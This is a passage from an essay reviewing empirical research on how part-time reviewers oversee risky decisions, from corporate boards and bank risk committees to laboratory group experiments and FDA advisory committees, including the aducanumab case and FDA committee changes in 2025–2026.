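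The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ferris and his co-authors looked at committee membership and fraud suits, which are weak measures of oversight. A director can belong to a committee and read none of its papers, and fraud suits are rare, so most of what a busy board misses never leads to one. Fich and Shivdasani looked at boards where most of the outside directors were overcommitted. One such director among ten may do little harm if colleagues cover for her. Ferris and his co-authors also found that directors of successful companies attract more seats. Busy directors are therefore probably abler than average, and their ability could hide the harm done by having too little time.

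Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013), in *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?*, offered an explanation consistent with both results. They studied companies that had recently gone public, where busy boards were common and were associated with higher company value. The benefit extended to all but the most established companies, and was smallest among very large ones like those Fich and Shivdasani had studied. Field and her co-authors argue that busy directors make good advisers because they bring experience and contacts, even if they are weaker at supervision, and that young companies have more use for advice.

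Again, the companies chose their directors, and a promising young company can attract people who are in high demand. But the distinction between advice and supervision is useful for release decisions. An expert who sits on six panels may give good advice on the design of a test a year before the product is ready, but her other five panels leave her less time to check four hundred pages of results in the week before release.

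### Deaths, illnesses and other interruptions

A cleaner test is to study directors who have less time for a company because of events unrelated to it. *Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) uses the deaths of directors and chief executives as those events.

Falato and his co-authors studied companies that shared a director with another company where a board member had died. Some of these directors had served on a committee with the person who died and had to take over some of that person's work. Nothing changed at their other companies except that the directors had less time for them. The study compared these companies with ones whose directors sat on the same board as the person who died but did not face the extra committee work. Share prices fell only at the companies whose directors had more work.

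This method deals with the worry that weak companies pick busy directors, because companies don't choose when a director's colleague dies. It also separates the effect of workload from the effects of grief and of bad news about the first company, which would reach all the directors there. The result still only shows how investors reacted, and they were guessing what a director's absence would cost. They may guess well about profits without knowing anything about a product's safety.

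Masulis and Zhang (2019), in *How Valuable Are Independent Directors?*, studied how independent directors behaved when distracted by events such as illness, a major award or serious trouble at their main employer. In a typical year, about a fifth of independent directors were significantly distracted. These directors attended fewer board meetings, resigned more often and traded less in the company's shares. Masulis and Zhang read the reduced trading as a sign that the directors knew less about the company.

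Companies with more distracted directors lost value, became less profitable and made worse acquisitions, and the quality of their accounts declined. The effects were stronger when those directors had important supervisory roles. Among the events that distracted directors, illness is better evidence that distraction caused the declines than trouble at a director's employer, because illness is unlikely to be related to the company's fortunes. Trouble at the employer could come from conditions that hurt both companies.

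If each member of a five-person panel had a one in five chance of being distracted in a given year, independently of the others, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one was distracted and a 26% chance that at least two were. Rules that depend on all five members reading everything carefully will therefore often fail. Naming a substitute, or letting a member postpone a vote, would help more than urging members to try harder.

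Directors can also respond to a heavier load by leaving. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz argue in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* that outside directors have reasons to resign when they expect bad news, since leaving protects their reputations and spares them the work. After surprise departures, companies had worse share returns and operating results, and were more likely to restate their earnings and face class actions for securities fraud. The director's absence may have caused some of this, but the simpler explanation is that the director left because they expected these problems.

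Fama and Jensen expected concern for reputation to make outside directors vigilant, but it can also give them a reason to leave just when the company most needs someone to ask questions. If they leave without explaining why, their warning is lost. The members who left Axon's ethics board at least published a statement that gave their reasons and passed on what they knew.

### Expertise and risk

There is little evidence that expert reviewers catch more than amateurs, partly because most studies measure expertise by job titles. Duchin and his co-authors checked whether their results came from directors' financial expertise, university posts or executive jobs elsewhere. Tung reports that such expertise had no significant effect on performance, and takes this as a sign that outside directors matter more as supervisors than as advisers. The result may equally mean that job titles are a poor guide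 to whether directors understand the decisions they review.

Banks are a closer comparison, because their boards approve risks and a crisis later shows which ones were bad. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) studied American bank holding companies around the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. They performed slightly better than other banks in those years and much worse during the crisis.

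Minton and her co-authors tested whether powerful chief executives had filled their boards with compliant experts, and rejected that explanation. They suggest that the experts understood the risks and supported them because, at the time, they looked good for shareholders. A bank's shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, while depositors, creditors and the government carry much of the loss beyond that, so a well-informed director acting for shareholders may accept more risk than the public would want. The banks were not assigned directors at random, and a bank planning to expand into complicated products might well have recruited experts for that purpose, but even then their expertise did not make the boards cautious.

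Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found a more encouraging pattern at the same kind of bank. They built an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was. Part of the index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest covered the board's risk committee, including its members' banking experience and how often it met.

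Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it, and their profits and share returns held up better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. The main doubt is whether culture explains these results, because a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, without the first causing the second. Measuring the score a year earlier rules out some forms of reverse causation, but it does not account for lasting cultural differences between banks.

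The studies are compatible if experts' effect on risk depends on the job they are given. Financial experts on a general board were there to help the bank make money, whereas the risk officer and the risk committee were assigned to limit losses. The officer also worked on this full time and was senior enough to be heard. Much of the index measures that officer's role, so it gives little support to the idea that a part-time committee could have limited losses alone. A part-time reviewer of hazardous products may need a senior person inside the company whose job is to find problems and who can report them directly to the reviewer.

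### Recalls, and what share prices leave out

Almost all of these studies judge a board by profits, share prices or the quality of accounts. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball, Post and Ketchen, 2021) instead examines decisions that affect the safety of people outside the company. It covers 4,271 medical product recalls that 92 listed companies made between 2002 and 2013 under the supervision of the US Food and Drug Administration.

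For the most serious defects, companies with women on their boards announced recalls 28 days (about 35%) sooner than companies with all-male boards. For minor defects, where managers have more discretion over whether to issue a recall, companies with women directors announced more than twice as many.

The first result matters if it is causal, because a month is a long time to leave a dangerous device in use. But companies that appoint women directors may differ in other ways, such as having better systems for handling complaints. The second result could mean that those boards were stricter or that their products had more small faults. The records also don't show what happened inside the companies, such as whether a director's question led managers to act sooner. Recall decisions are made after complaints have shown that something is wrong, whereas reviewers deciding on a release have less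 evidence and no reports of injuries yet.

A good decision can look bad, depending on which outcome a study measures. Suppose a product would earn a company $50 million but has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of harm to people who are not its customers. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the profit. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of any harm, its expected cost is $10 million, and releasing the product adds $40 million to its expected value. A board that refuses the release gives up that $40 million, and its decision would look like a mistake in a study of share prices. The expert bank boards may have made the opposite kind of decision, which looked good by the usual measures until the losses arrived.

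Some of these results about profit apply to safety review better than others. The evidence from deaths and illnesses, which is the strongest in this field, gives good reason to expect that an overloaded safety reviewer will also do worse, because whether directors turn up and have time to read depends little on what they are reading. Results about which directors raise a company's value apply much less well, because the reviewer of a hazardous product may be there to stop something profitable.

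Companies choose their own boards, which also makes the effect of oversight harder to measure for technology releases than in finance. Finance researchers can study thousands of listed companies, and occasionally a new rule or an unexpected death changes some boards and not others, so they can compare the two groups. Few organisations have a panel that can stop a dangerous release, and most of those set it up voluntarily. A company that did so may already have been more careful than its rivals, or may have wanted a reputation for care, and comparing accident records could not separate the panel's effect from either of these.

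## What happens in the meeting: minutes, votes and laboratory groups

Profits and share prices at best show the results of a board's work. To learn how directors behave when management brings them a proposal, researchers need records of the meetings, which companies nearly always keep private. Two researchers obtained confidential minutes from Israel, and others have used votes that Chinese companies must publish. Psychologists and economists have also given groups decisions to make in the laboratory, where the researchers know the right answer and can count how many groups find it.

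### A year of minutes from eleven companies

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies. The state owned nine of them outright and about half of the other two. The 4,758 pages of minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, from one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv coded every item by hand, noting its subject, whether the board made a decision or only heard an update, and whether the directors went along with the chief executive.

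The boards and committees heard 1,422 updates and made 1,037 decisions. They rejected the chief executive's proposal outright in 0.9% of decisions and partly in another 1.5%. Full and partial rejections together made up 1% of decisions on business matters, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. Directors were unanimous in 96.7% of votes.

Boards were more active than their votes alone suggest. They asked for more information or a later update on 8% of items, and took some initiative on 8.1%. That initiative ranged from revising the details of a lease before approving it to writing a new policy. These percentages are per item, and a meeting covered about six items on average. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or failed to vote fully in line with the chief executive.

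Some of this activity had little effect on what the company did. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach classed 67% of the items that boards discussed as supervision, but that category includes approving old minutes and choosing someone to chair the meeting. Updates can also come too late to matter. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive regularly updated the board on his negotiations with the candidates. He then chose one himself and explained his choice to the directors. They never formally approved the choice, though they approved the legal papers two meetings later.

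Management offered more than one option in only about 1% of decisions. Directors sometimes asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted to know which one the chief executive preferred. One board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions because the people involved could not agree. The directors refused, told the parties to settle it themselves, and took a position only after several months, when they had no alternative. A rule that management must always present two options might therefore achieve little if reviewers just ask which one to pick.

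At two of the companies, directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget needed large cuts. One board made its chief executive write a new budget. The other chief executive said he saw the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget unchanged. That vote counts as agreement in the data. The directors had the formal authority to refuse the budget and knew enough to object, but they were probably unwilling to risk losing their chief executive over it. A manager who has staked his job on a launch date could put the same pressure on a release panel.

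Another chief executive was good at starting projects but poor at running the company. As the operating figures he regularly reported to the board got worse, he stopped reporting them. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts this behaviour from a manager who wants to keep control. He still lost the job, perhaps because directors who had been receiving the figures could notice when they stopped. The directors eventually agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found a post elsewhere, and the company announced his departure as an ordinary resignation.

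The minutes leave out conversations outside the boardroom, so a proposal that a chief executive dropped after a phone call would not appear in them. Schwartz-Ziv checked her coding at least twice, but nobody else coded the same items independently. The directors were also unusual in that ministers appointed them, their reappointment did not depend on performance, and they earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. They might have had less reason to work hard than directors elsewhere, although interviews with directors of large public companies describe a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive.

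The records also suggest that boards spend little time together. The Israeli boards met about 14 times a year, plus committee meetings. Listed Chinese companies held an average of 7.4 board meetings a year and considered 3.6 proposals at each, according to a 2004 survey by the Shanghai Stock Exchange's research centre. Neither figure includes the time directors spend reading, which minutes do not record.

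### When companies must publish dissent

Since 2004, listed Chinese companies have had to disclose how their independent directors vote, including who dissented and why. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers every case from 2004 to 2012 in which at least one independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. There were 859 such proposals, at about 0.6% of all board meetings.

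At 3.6 proposals a meeting, that is dissent on roughly 0.2% of proposals, less than a tenth of the rate of split votes in the Israeli minutes. Jiang and her co-authors suggest that China's more consensus-driven culture may help explain why dissent is rare there. Publicity may be another reason. When a company disclosed a dissenting vote, its share price fell by 2.6% on average and press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level that week. Directors and managers who expect this have good reason to settle disagreements before the vote.

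Dissent rarely stopped a proposal. The median board had nine members, three of them independent, so even if all three opposed a proposal, they would lose six to three. In 597 of the 859 cases, only one independent director dissented. But by dissenting, directors alerted people outside the company that something might be wrong. Banks became less willing to lend to the company, and regulators took more enforcement action. A lone reviewer on a panel that keeps its votes confidential could not alert outsiders this way.

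Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain who dissented. Younger directors dissented more often than older ones, probably because they had longer careers ahead of them and more to gain from a good reputation. Directors with strong reputations, judged by press mentions and number of board seats, also dissented more. A director on several boards may have less time to read the briefing but be more willing to object to it, since losing one seat matters less.

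First-term directors dissented less than second-term directors. Chinese independent directors could serve at most two three-year terms at a company, so in their second term they had no reappointment to lose. The difference fits Warther's model, in which directors stay quiet because management can replace them. But second-term directors also know the company better, and that alone might make them more confident about objecting. If fear of losing the seat is the main reason for the difference, a single longer term that management cannot renew or cut short should make reviewers more outspoken from the start.

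It is unclear whether dissent helps or harms a director's career. Jiang and her co-authors found that dissenters later gained more seats at other companies than non-dissenting colleagues on the same board. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese directors, found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships in the long run, possibly because many companies prefer lax supervisors. Both findings could be true if a few companies look for strict directors and the rest avoid them. Either way, a director considering an objection cannot rely on being rewarded for it.

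### Facts that stay with one person

Minutes and votes cannot show whether a board made the right decision. Psychologists avoid this problem with the hidden profile, a group task whose right answer members can find only by sharing facts that each of them alone knows.

Suppose an engineer, a doctor and a lawyer must decide whether to release a medical device. All three have read a briefing that gives two reasons to release it. Each also knows one reason to wait that the others do not. The engineer has heard of a weak component, the doctor has seen a similar device injure a patient, and the lawyer knows that a supplier is under investigation. If all five reasons carry the same weight, each arrives at the meeting favouring release, by two reasons to one, although together they know three reasons to wait and only two to release.

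In the earlier example of five reviewers and one flaw, the briefing sometimes left out the flaw, so nobody could spot it. These three reviewers have all the facts they need between them, but they have to mention them. If each reviewer remembers and mentions any given fact 70% of the time, all three private reasons come out in only 34% of meetings (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A reason that all three know comes out 97% of the time, because only one of them has to mention it. Shared facts therefore dominate the discussion even when nobody is biased or hiding anything. Colleagues can also correct someone who misremembers a shared fact, but not someone who misremembers a fact nobody else knew.

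The task dates from an experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985). In it, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when the information was divided to create a hidden profile.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind from 25 years and found that groups often fail to share what only one member knows. A 2007 review put groups' usual success rate on the task at between zero and 30%. Sharing also seems to matter outside this task. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better, though this may be because abler teams tend to do both.

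Most participants in hidden-profile experiments were students. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave the task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, about three-quarters of whom sat on supervisory boards. Groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a management job. Candidate B had seven good points and three bad ones, while A and C each had four good points and six bad ones.

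Each member read only part of each profile. All three read the same four good points about A, but each read a different two of his six bad points, so A looked better than he was. C's profile was divided the same way. For B, they all read the same three bad points but only three of the seven good ones. Eight other board members read the complete profiles, and all of them chose B.

Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) chose B. In 35 of the groups, at least two members had favoured the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate. The groups were fairly confident in their choices, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they had chosen well. Groups that began with a majority were more confident than the rest.

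These board members did about as well as Stasser and Titus's groups, so boardroom experience does not seem to protect people from this mistake. The conditions were harder than in most real meetings, though. Participants had ten minutes to memorise their sheets, could not take notes, and gave the sheets back before they talked. Nobody told them that their colleagues had different information. Reviewers of a product can keep the briefing in front of them, usually know who the specialists are, and can postpone the decision. However, Coffeng and colleagues point out that earlier research linked familiarity between group members with less sharing of information, so a board that has met for years might share less than strangers would.

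Researchers design hidden-profile tasks to give a wrong first impression, so the 19% can't be used to estimate how often real boards are right. When the briefing favours the right choice, the initial majority will usually be right. How well the result applies to boards depends on how often their decisions about risky releases resemble these tasks. They probably do when managers describe the benefits to everyone but each specialist on the panel knows about a different hazard.

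Appointing a panel instead of a single reviewer does not guarantee caution. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, a conference abstract that combines 33 articles, describes the results of five decades of research as mixed. It found an overall tendency for groups to take more risk than their members would alone.

### Outsiders who cannot see the evidence

Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003), in *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, studied groups in which some members could profit from the wrong answer, unlike hidden-profile groups, where everyone wants the right one. They put business students into boards of seven, usually with three insiders and four outsiders. In each round, a chip was drawn from a bucket in which half the chips were white, for a good project, and half were red, for a bad one. Only the insiders saw the chip.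 The whole board then talked, and everyone voted in private.

Insiders earned more whenever the board accepted the project, whether it was good or bad. Outsiders earned more from acceptance only when the project was good. In a follow-up with higher payments, Gillette, Noe and Rebello, in *Board structures around the world*, paid each outsider $2.10 if the board accepted a good project, $0.30 if it accepted a bad one and $1.50 if it refused. Without any information, an outsider would earn an average of $1.20 if the board accepted every project, less than the $1.50 from refusing every project. If the insiders always tell the truth, the outsiders can accept only the good projects and earn $1.80 on average.

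The insiders would like to pass off a red chip as white. But if the outsiders expect this, they will refuse every project, and the insiders will earn less than if they had told the truth and had the good projects accepted. When an insider voted against the other insiders or against the board's decision, there was also a one-in-five chance that the experimenters would fine all the insiders. An insider who lied alone could not change the result of the vote and risked the fine, so insiders had little reason to lie unless the others did too.

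In the first experiment, boards with only insiders accepted every bad project. Boards with four outsiders always made the right decision when the experimenters reshuffled members between rounds. The fine made little difference, which suggests the outsiders' power to refuse was enough to keep the insiders honest.

Boards that kept the same members for all ten rounds did less well. On four of the five, the insiders tried to fool the outsiders the first time they drew a red chip. Outsiders who had accepted a bad project sometimes refused good ones soon afterwards, which shows how one successful deception can make reviewers distrust sound proposals. With the fine in place, these boards made the right decision after 95% of bad draws but only 60% of good ones. The 60% comes from ten draws, and one board made most of the errors. Other boards with fixed membership did better under slightly different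 rules for discussion, so this is weak evidence that long acquaintance does harm.

The follow-up compared several kinds of board, with members reshuffled between rounds:

| Composition | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Four insiders and three outsiders on one board | 61.7% |
| Four insiders on one board, three outsiders on a second board with a veto | 80% |
| Three insiders and four outsiders on one board | at least 93.3% |
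| One insider and six outsiders on one board | at least 93.3% |

Boards with an outsider majority did clearly better than boards with an outsider minority. The second row is closest to a release panel that meets separately from management. The insiders voted first, then one of them reported the vote to the outsiders and answered their questions. This arrangement stopped many more bad projects than an insider majority did, but it also refused more good projects than any of the single boards. Perhaps outsiders found it harder to judge whether to trust someone who came in only to report. Hearing from only one insider cannot fully explain the refusals of good projects, because boards with one insider did very well.

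These results depend on the outsiders preferring to refuse when they know nothing. With the payments above, an uninformed outsider would do better by accepting everything if more than two-thirds of projects were good. The threat to refuse everything would then not be credible, and the insiders could lie about the bad projects without losing the good ones. Most products that companies bring to reviewers are probably sound, so real reviewers may be in that position. They could restore the threat by refusing any release that comes without evidence they can check.

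Gillette and her co-authors expected their findings to apply beyond students. They cited experiments in which professionals and students behaved alike, and argued that people deal with self-interested experts in much the same way in many settings. They may be right about people's willingness to lie or trust, but a bigger concern is that the experiment simplified the problem people faced. The insiders knew for certain whether a project was good, and the outsiders found out at the end of each round. Real managers may not know whether a product is dangerous, and an accident may take years to happen or never happen, so outsiders get little practice at telling honest managers from dishonest ones.

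### What reviewers expect to answer for

Directors also vote differently when they think they could be punished for negligence. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* studied independent directors in China who shared a board with a director whom regulators had penalised for negligence. They voted against management more often after the penalty, and the effect lasted a long time. It was stronger when the two directors had the same professional background or gender, and when the observing director's own company was more likely to face a penalty.

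Their legal duties had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that the risk of a penalty now seemed more real. A rule that nobody has ever enforced may therefore do little to make reviewers careful. But more votes against management do not necessarily mean better decisions. Under Chinese law, an independent director who dissents can escape punishment if the proposal later harms shareholders, and Jiang and her co-authors found that abstaining gave the same protection as voting against. A frightened director can therefore abstain without having read the proposal.

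Regulators or shareholders can judge a reviewer's decisions by their results or by how the reviewer reached them. Results are a poor guide when accidents are rare. Suppose one product in a hundred would cause a serious accident. A careless reviewer approves every product, while a careful one catches 80% of the dangerous ones. After ten products, the careless reviewer still has a 90% chance of a clean record, against 98% for the careful one. Almost nobody could tell them apart from their records, and a careless reviewer who knows this has little reason to change. After every meeting, however, regulators or shareholders can check whether the reviewers read the test results and what they asked for.

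Reviewers can follow a good procedure and still decide badly. Coffeng and colleagues gave half of their laboratory groups a formal method for weighing the candidates. These groups took longer and felt they had weighed the pros and cons better than the others did, but they did not choose the best candidate more often. An inspector who checked only whether the form had been filled in would have approved of these groups. It would be more useful to ask which facts came up in the meeting that were not in the briefing.

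A reviewer's willingness to dissent also depends on whom they have to please. First-term directors in China needed management's support to keep their seats, and they dissented less. The later gains of those who did dissent depended on other companies finding out how they had voted. A confidential panel whose members management can reappoint discourages dissent in both ways, since its members answer mainly to management and nobody else can see their work.

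### Meeting practices that might help

Consultants and governance experts recommend many ways of running a better meeting, but few have good evidence behind them.

One suggestion is that members write down their views before any discussion. Every participant in Coffeng's experiment did this, and the groups still usually chose the wrong candidate. But their notes stayed private, so the experiment did not test whether circulating them helps. Circulating written views might still embolden the silent doubters in Warther's model. It would not have helped the three reviewers of the medical device, who would all have written that they favoured release. They needed to list what each of them knew about the device, whichever way they were leaning. Such lists are a sensible extension of the research, but none of these experiments tested them.

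Another common suggestion is to assign somebody to disagree. Coffeng and colleagues tried a version in which each member drew a card and had to speak for the candidate on it, whatever their own preference. Other groups filled in a sheet rating every candidate on ten qualities. Across both methods, three of 21 groups found the best candidate, compared with five of 21 groups that talked freely. There were too few groups to rule out a modest benefit, and the comparison was not fully random because participants' methods depended on which regional meeting they attended. In an earlier experiment, Greitemeyer and others (2006) also found that assigning advocates did not improve decisions, although it increased the sharing of information.

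*Uncovering hidden profiles*, a 2013 experiment by Waddell and others, is more encouraging. Groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, and the researchers warned that the benefit might shrink when the hidden profile was stronger. Coffeng and colleagues say the improvement appeared in a subset of only 25 groups, which they consider too few for a firm conclusion.

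Real disagreement may work better than the assigned kind, but it does not reliably lead a group to the right decision either. Six of Coffeng's groups abandoned the candidate most members had favoured at the start, and four of those six switched to the lone dissenter's choice. In another seven groups, each member began with a different favourite. As there were only three candidates, someone in each of those groups must have favoured B, the best candidate, yet none of the seven groups chose B.

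Many governance codes call for outside directors to meet without management. In the Israeli companies, the chief executive attended virtually every board and committee meeting, so the minutes can't be used to compare meetings with and without him. The directors who agreed among themselves that their chief executive had to go must have talked without him at some point, but this is one case, and they did it without a formal session.

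Gillette and her co-authors came closer to testing whether private sessions help. In most versions of their first experiment, outsiders could talk privately before the draw, but in two versions the only discussion was among the whole board. Removing private discussion did no visible harm, although the experimenters ran each of those two versions in a single session of ten rounds. When they forbade all discussion, votes matched the best pattern, in which insiders were honest and outsiders trusted them, only 30% of the time, compared with at least 80% in the other versions. The outsiders needed the truth about a single chip, which only the insiders could give them. A private session is more likely to help when reviewers want to compare doubts about the managers themselves, which the outsiders in this experiment had no reason to do.

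Letting people consult their documents during the discussion has somewhat better support. Coffeng and colleagues cite a 2015 review of hidden-profile research, which found that access to the information during a meeting can increase sharing. It takes almost no effort and addresses one likely cause of the failures, which is that a fact known to only one person is lost if that person forgets it.

Outsiders in Gillette's experiments could question the insiders but could not delay the vote to wait for better evidence. The Israeli boards asked for more information or a later update on 8% of items, though the minutes do not show whether those requests led to better decisions. The minutes show that part-time directors will ask for information even when they almost never vote against the chief executive, so a release panel could require management to answer such requests before the product is released.

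## Part-time committees that review drugs, clinical trials and spaceflight

Medicine and spaceflight have used part-time reviewers for decades, and they often have better records of what happened to the reviewers' advice than company boards do. Four kinds of reviewer are worth comparing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, consults advisory committees about some of them. A data monitoring committee is a part-time panel of outside experts that sees a clinical trial's interim results and can recommend stopping it. Research ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, decide whether a study on people may begin. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel advises NASA, the American space agency.

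| Body | Members | What they see | What they can do | Who receives the advice or decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisory committee | Outside doctors and scientists, with patient, consumer and industry representatives | Briefings from the company and from FDA staff | Vote on a question that the FDA writes | The FDA, which may go against the vote |
| Data monitoring committee | A few outside doctors and at least one statistician | Results by treatment group, while the trial is still running | Recommend changing or stopping the trial | The trial's sponsor, which makes the decision |
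| Research ethics board | At least five people, including a scientist and a non-scientist | The researchers' plan and supporting documents | Approve, change or refuse the study | The researchers, who need its approval |
| NASA's safety panel | Nine people, of whom up to four may work for NASA | NASA's safety studies and operating plans | Advise | NASA and Congress, neither of which has to act |

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

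Full-time FDA staff review the trial results for every new drug. When the agency wants outside advice, it calls a committee together and asks for a vote. The drug company presents its case and the FDA's reviewers present theirs, so members hear two accounts of the same data, whereas a company board usually hears only management's. By law, committee meetings are open to the public, with rare exceptions.

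Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings at which FDA advisory committees voted between 2008 and 2015. Of these, 271 concerned a product's first approval, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. Disagreement was more likely when the committee was divided, but it was not associated with members' conflicts of interest, statements by public speakers or media coverage.

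Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and seem to have found the reverse. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 97% of the new drugs its committees had supported but had declined only 67% of those they had opposed. When the FDA disagreed with a committee, it was usually more lenient.

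The two studies differ mostly in how long after the vote they counted the FDA's decisions. Zhang and her co-authors counted what the FDA did within a year. At one year, the later study had 30 disagreements about new drugs, and the FDA was stricter than the committee in 22 (73%), very close to the earlier result. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and in 20 the FDA had approved a drug against the committee's advice. The FDA usually follows a negative vote for the first year, but later approves some of the drugs the committee voted against.

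Some of the late approvals may have been sound, because companies had time to produce new evidence. The FDA rarely took that evidence back to the committee, but it held a second committee vote on eight new drugs. Six of them had failed to win the committee's support the first time. All eight won it the second time and then got approval.

Across all types of decision, the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes. Like a count of refusals, this figure doesn't show how much influence the advisers had. Daval and colleagues mention three possible explanations: the FDA may find its advisers convincing, the advisers may be good at guessing what the FDA already intends, or the FDA may arrange meetings to get the answer it wants. The timing of approvals is slightly more informative. Among drugs that eventually reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after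 an unfavourable one. But a weak drug would probably get an unfavourable vote and take longer to approve even if the committee had no influence.

The FDA also chooses which drugs its committees see. It held 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to earlier research cited by Daval and colleagues. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets this as a strategy in which the agency uses committees to make its decisions look legitimate and avoids them when it plans a controversial reversal. The numbers fit that explanation, but the FDA may also hold fewer meetings because they are expensive and slow to prepare. It does seem to have avoided a committee in one case. Its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third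 dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorised it without asking the committee again.

### Aducanumab

The best-known case of an overridden vote is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen. In one of its two large trials, but not the other, patients on a high dose declined more slowly than patients on a placebo. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the successful trial, taken alone, gave strong evidence that the drug worked. Eight voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain.

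The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that argument. An agency that writes the committee's question can later decide that another question matters more, and the vote then has little bearing on the decision.

Three members of the committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, had a well-known dispute with the FDA before he co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which counted the agency's disagreements. Anyone can check the counts against the public records they come from.

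The vote may still have mattered after the drug was approved. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered the drug only for patients in approved trials, few people took it, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling it. Insurers and doctors had their own doubts about the evidence, but they could also read a public transcript of independent experts explaining its flaws. Published dissent at Chinese companies similarly made banks more cautious about lending.

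### Committees that depend on who runs the agency

In 2025 the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings and went against the committee's vote in three, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. From 2020 to 2024 the rate of disagreement was 16%. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would happen about 9% of the time, so the increase could be due to chance.

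The fall in the number of meetings was more deliberate. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug division, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs because they repeated work and took a great deal of effort. He later seemed to retreat from this. But according to McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, the agency held no meeting about a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Regulatory consultants quoted there said the public had lost a record of how the agency weighed evidence.

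The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more advisory committee meetings, but getting the right people for them was harder. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* found that in July the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, and that the agency could wait until two days before a meeting to name who would attend. Temporary members can bring knowledge of a particular disease, but two days gives the public very little time to check who they are.

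That committee met on consecutive days at the end of July. On the first day, it voted nine to three against deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for heart disease in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Competing briefings help a committee only if both sides agree on the question it is meant to answer. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* describes a meeting at which the company and the FDA could not agree on which statistical analysis the members should judge.

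On the second day the committee voted ten to three for Replimune's melanoma drug, although FDA reviewers had called its main trial "not interpretable", as BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reported. The FDA had rejected the drug twice but approved it in August. The committee may have changed the agency's mind, but the agency's new leaders were reversing several of their predecessors' decisions and might have approved the drug anyway.

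A committee's independence also depends on who picks its members. In July 2026 the FDA asked a panel about easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved products popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the panel would include experts who promote such products. The panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe or useful, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). If the FDA then approved wider use, a study that counted how often its decisions matched panel votes would record this as the agency following its advisers' advice.

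On 30 September the FDA (2026) announced a national search for new committee members. Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December, and the government has named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The White House had already withdrawn its nominee for the permanent job, Heidi Overton. She had told senators that the committees would meet but did not firmly promise to keep all of them (BioSpace, *White House yanks Overton nomination hours before committee vote*). In under two years these committees have gone from routine to nearly unused and then partly recovered, mostly after changes in the agency's leadership.

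### Watching a trial while it runs

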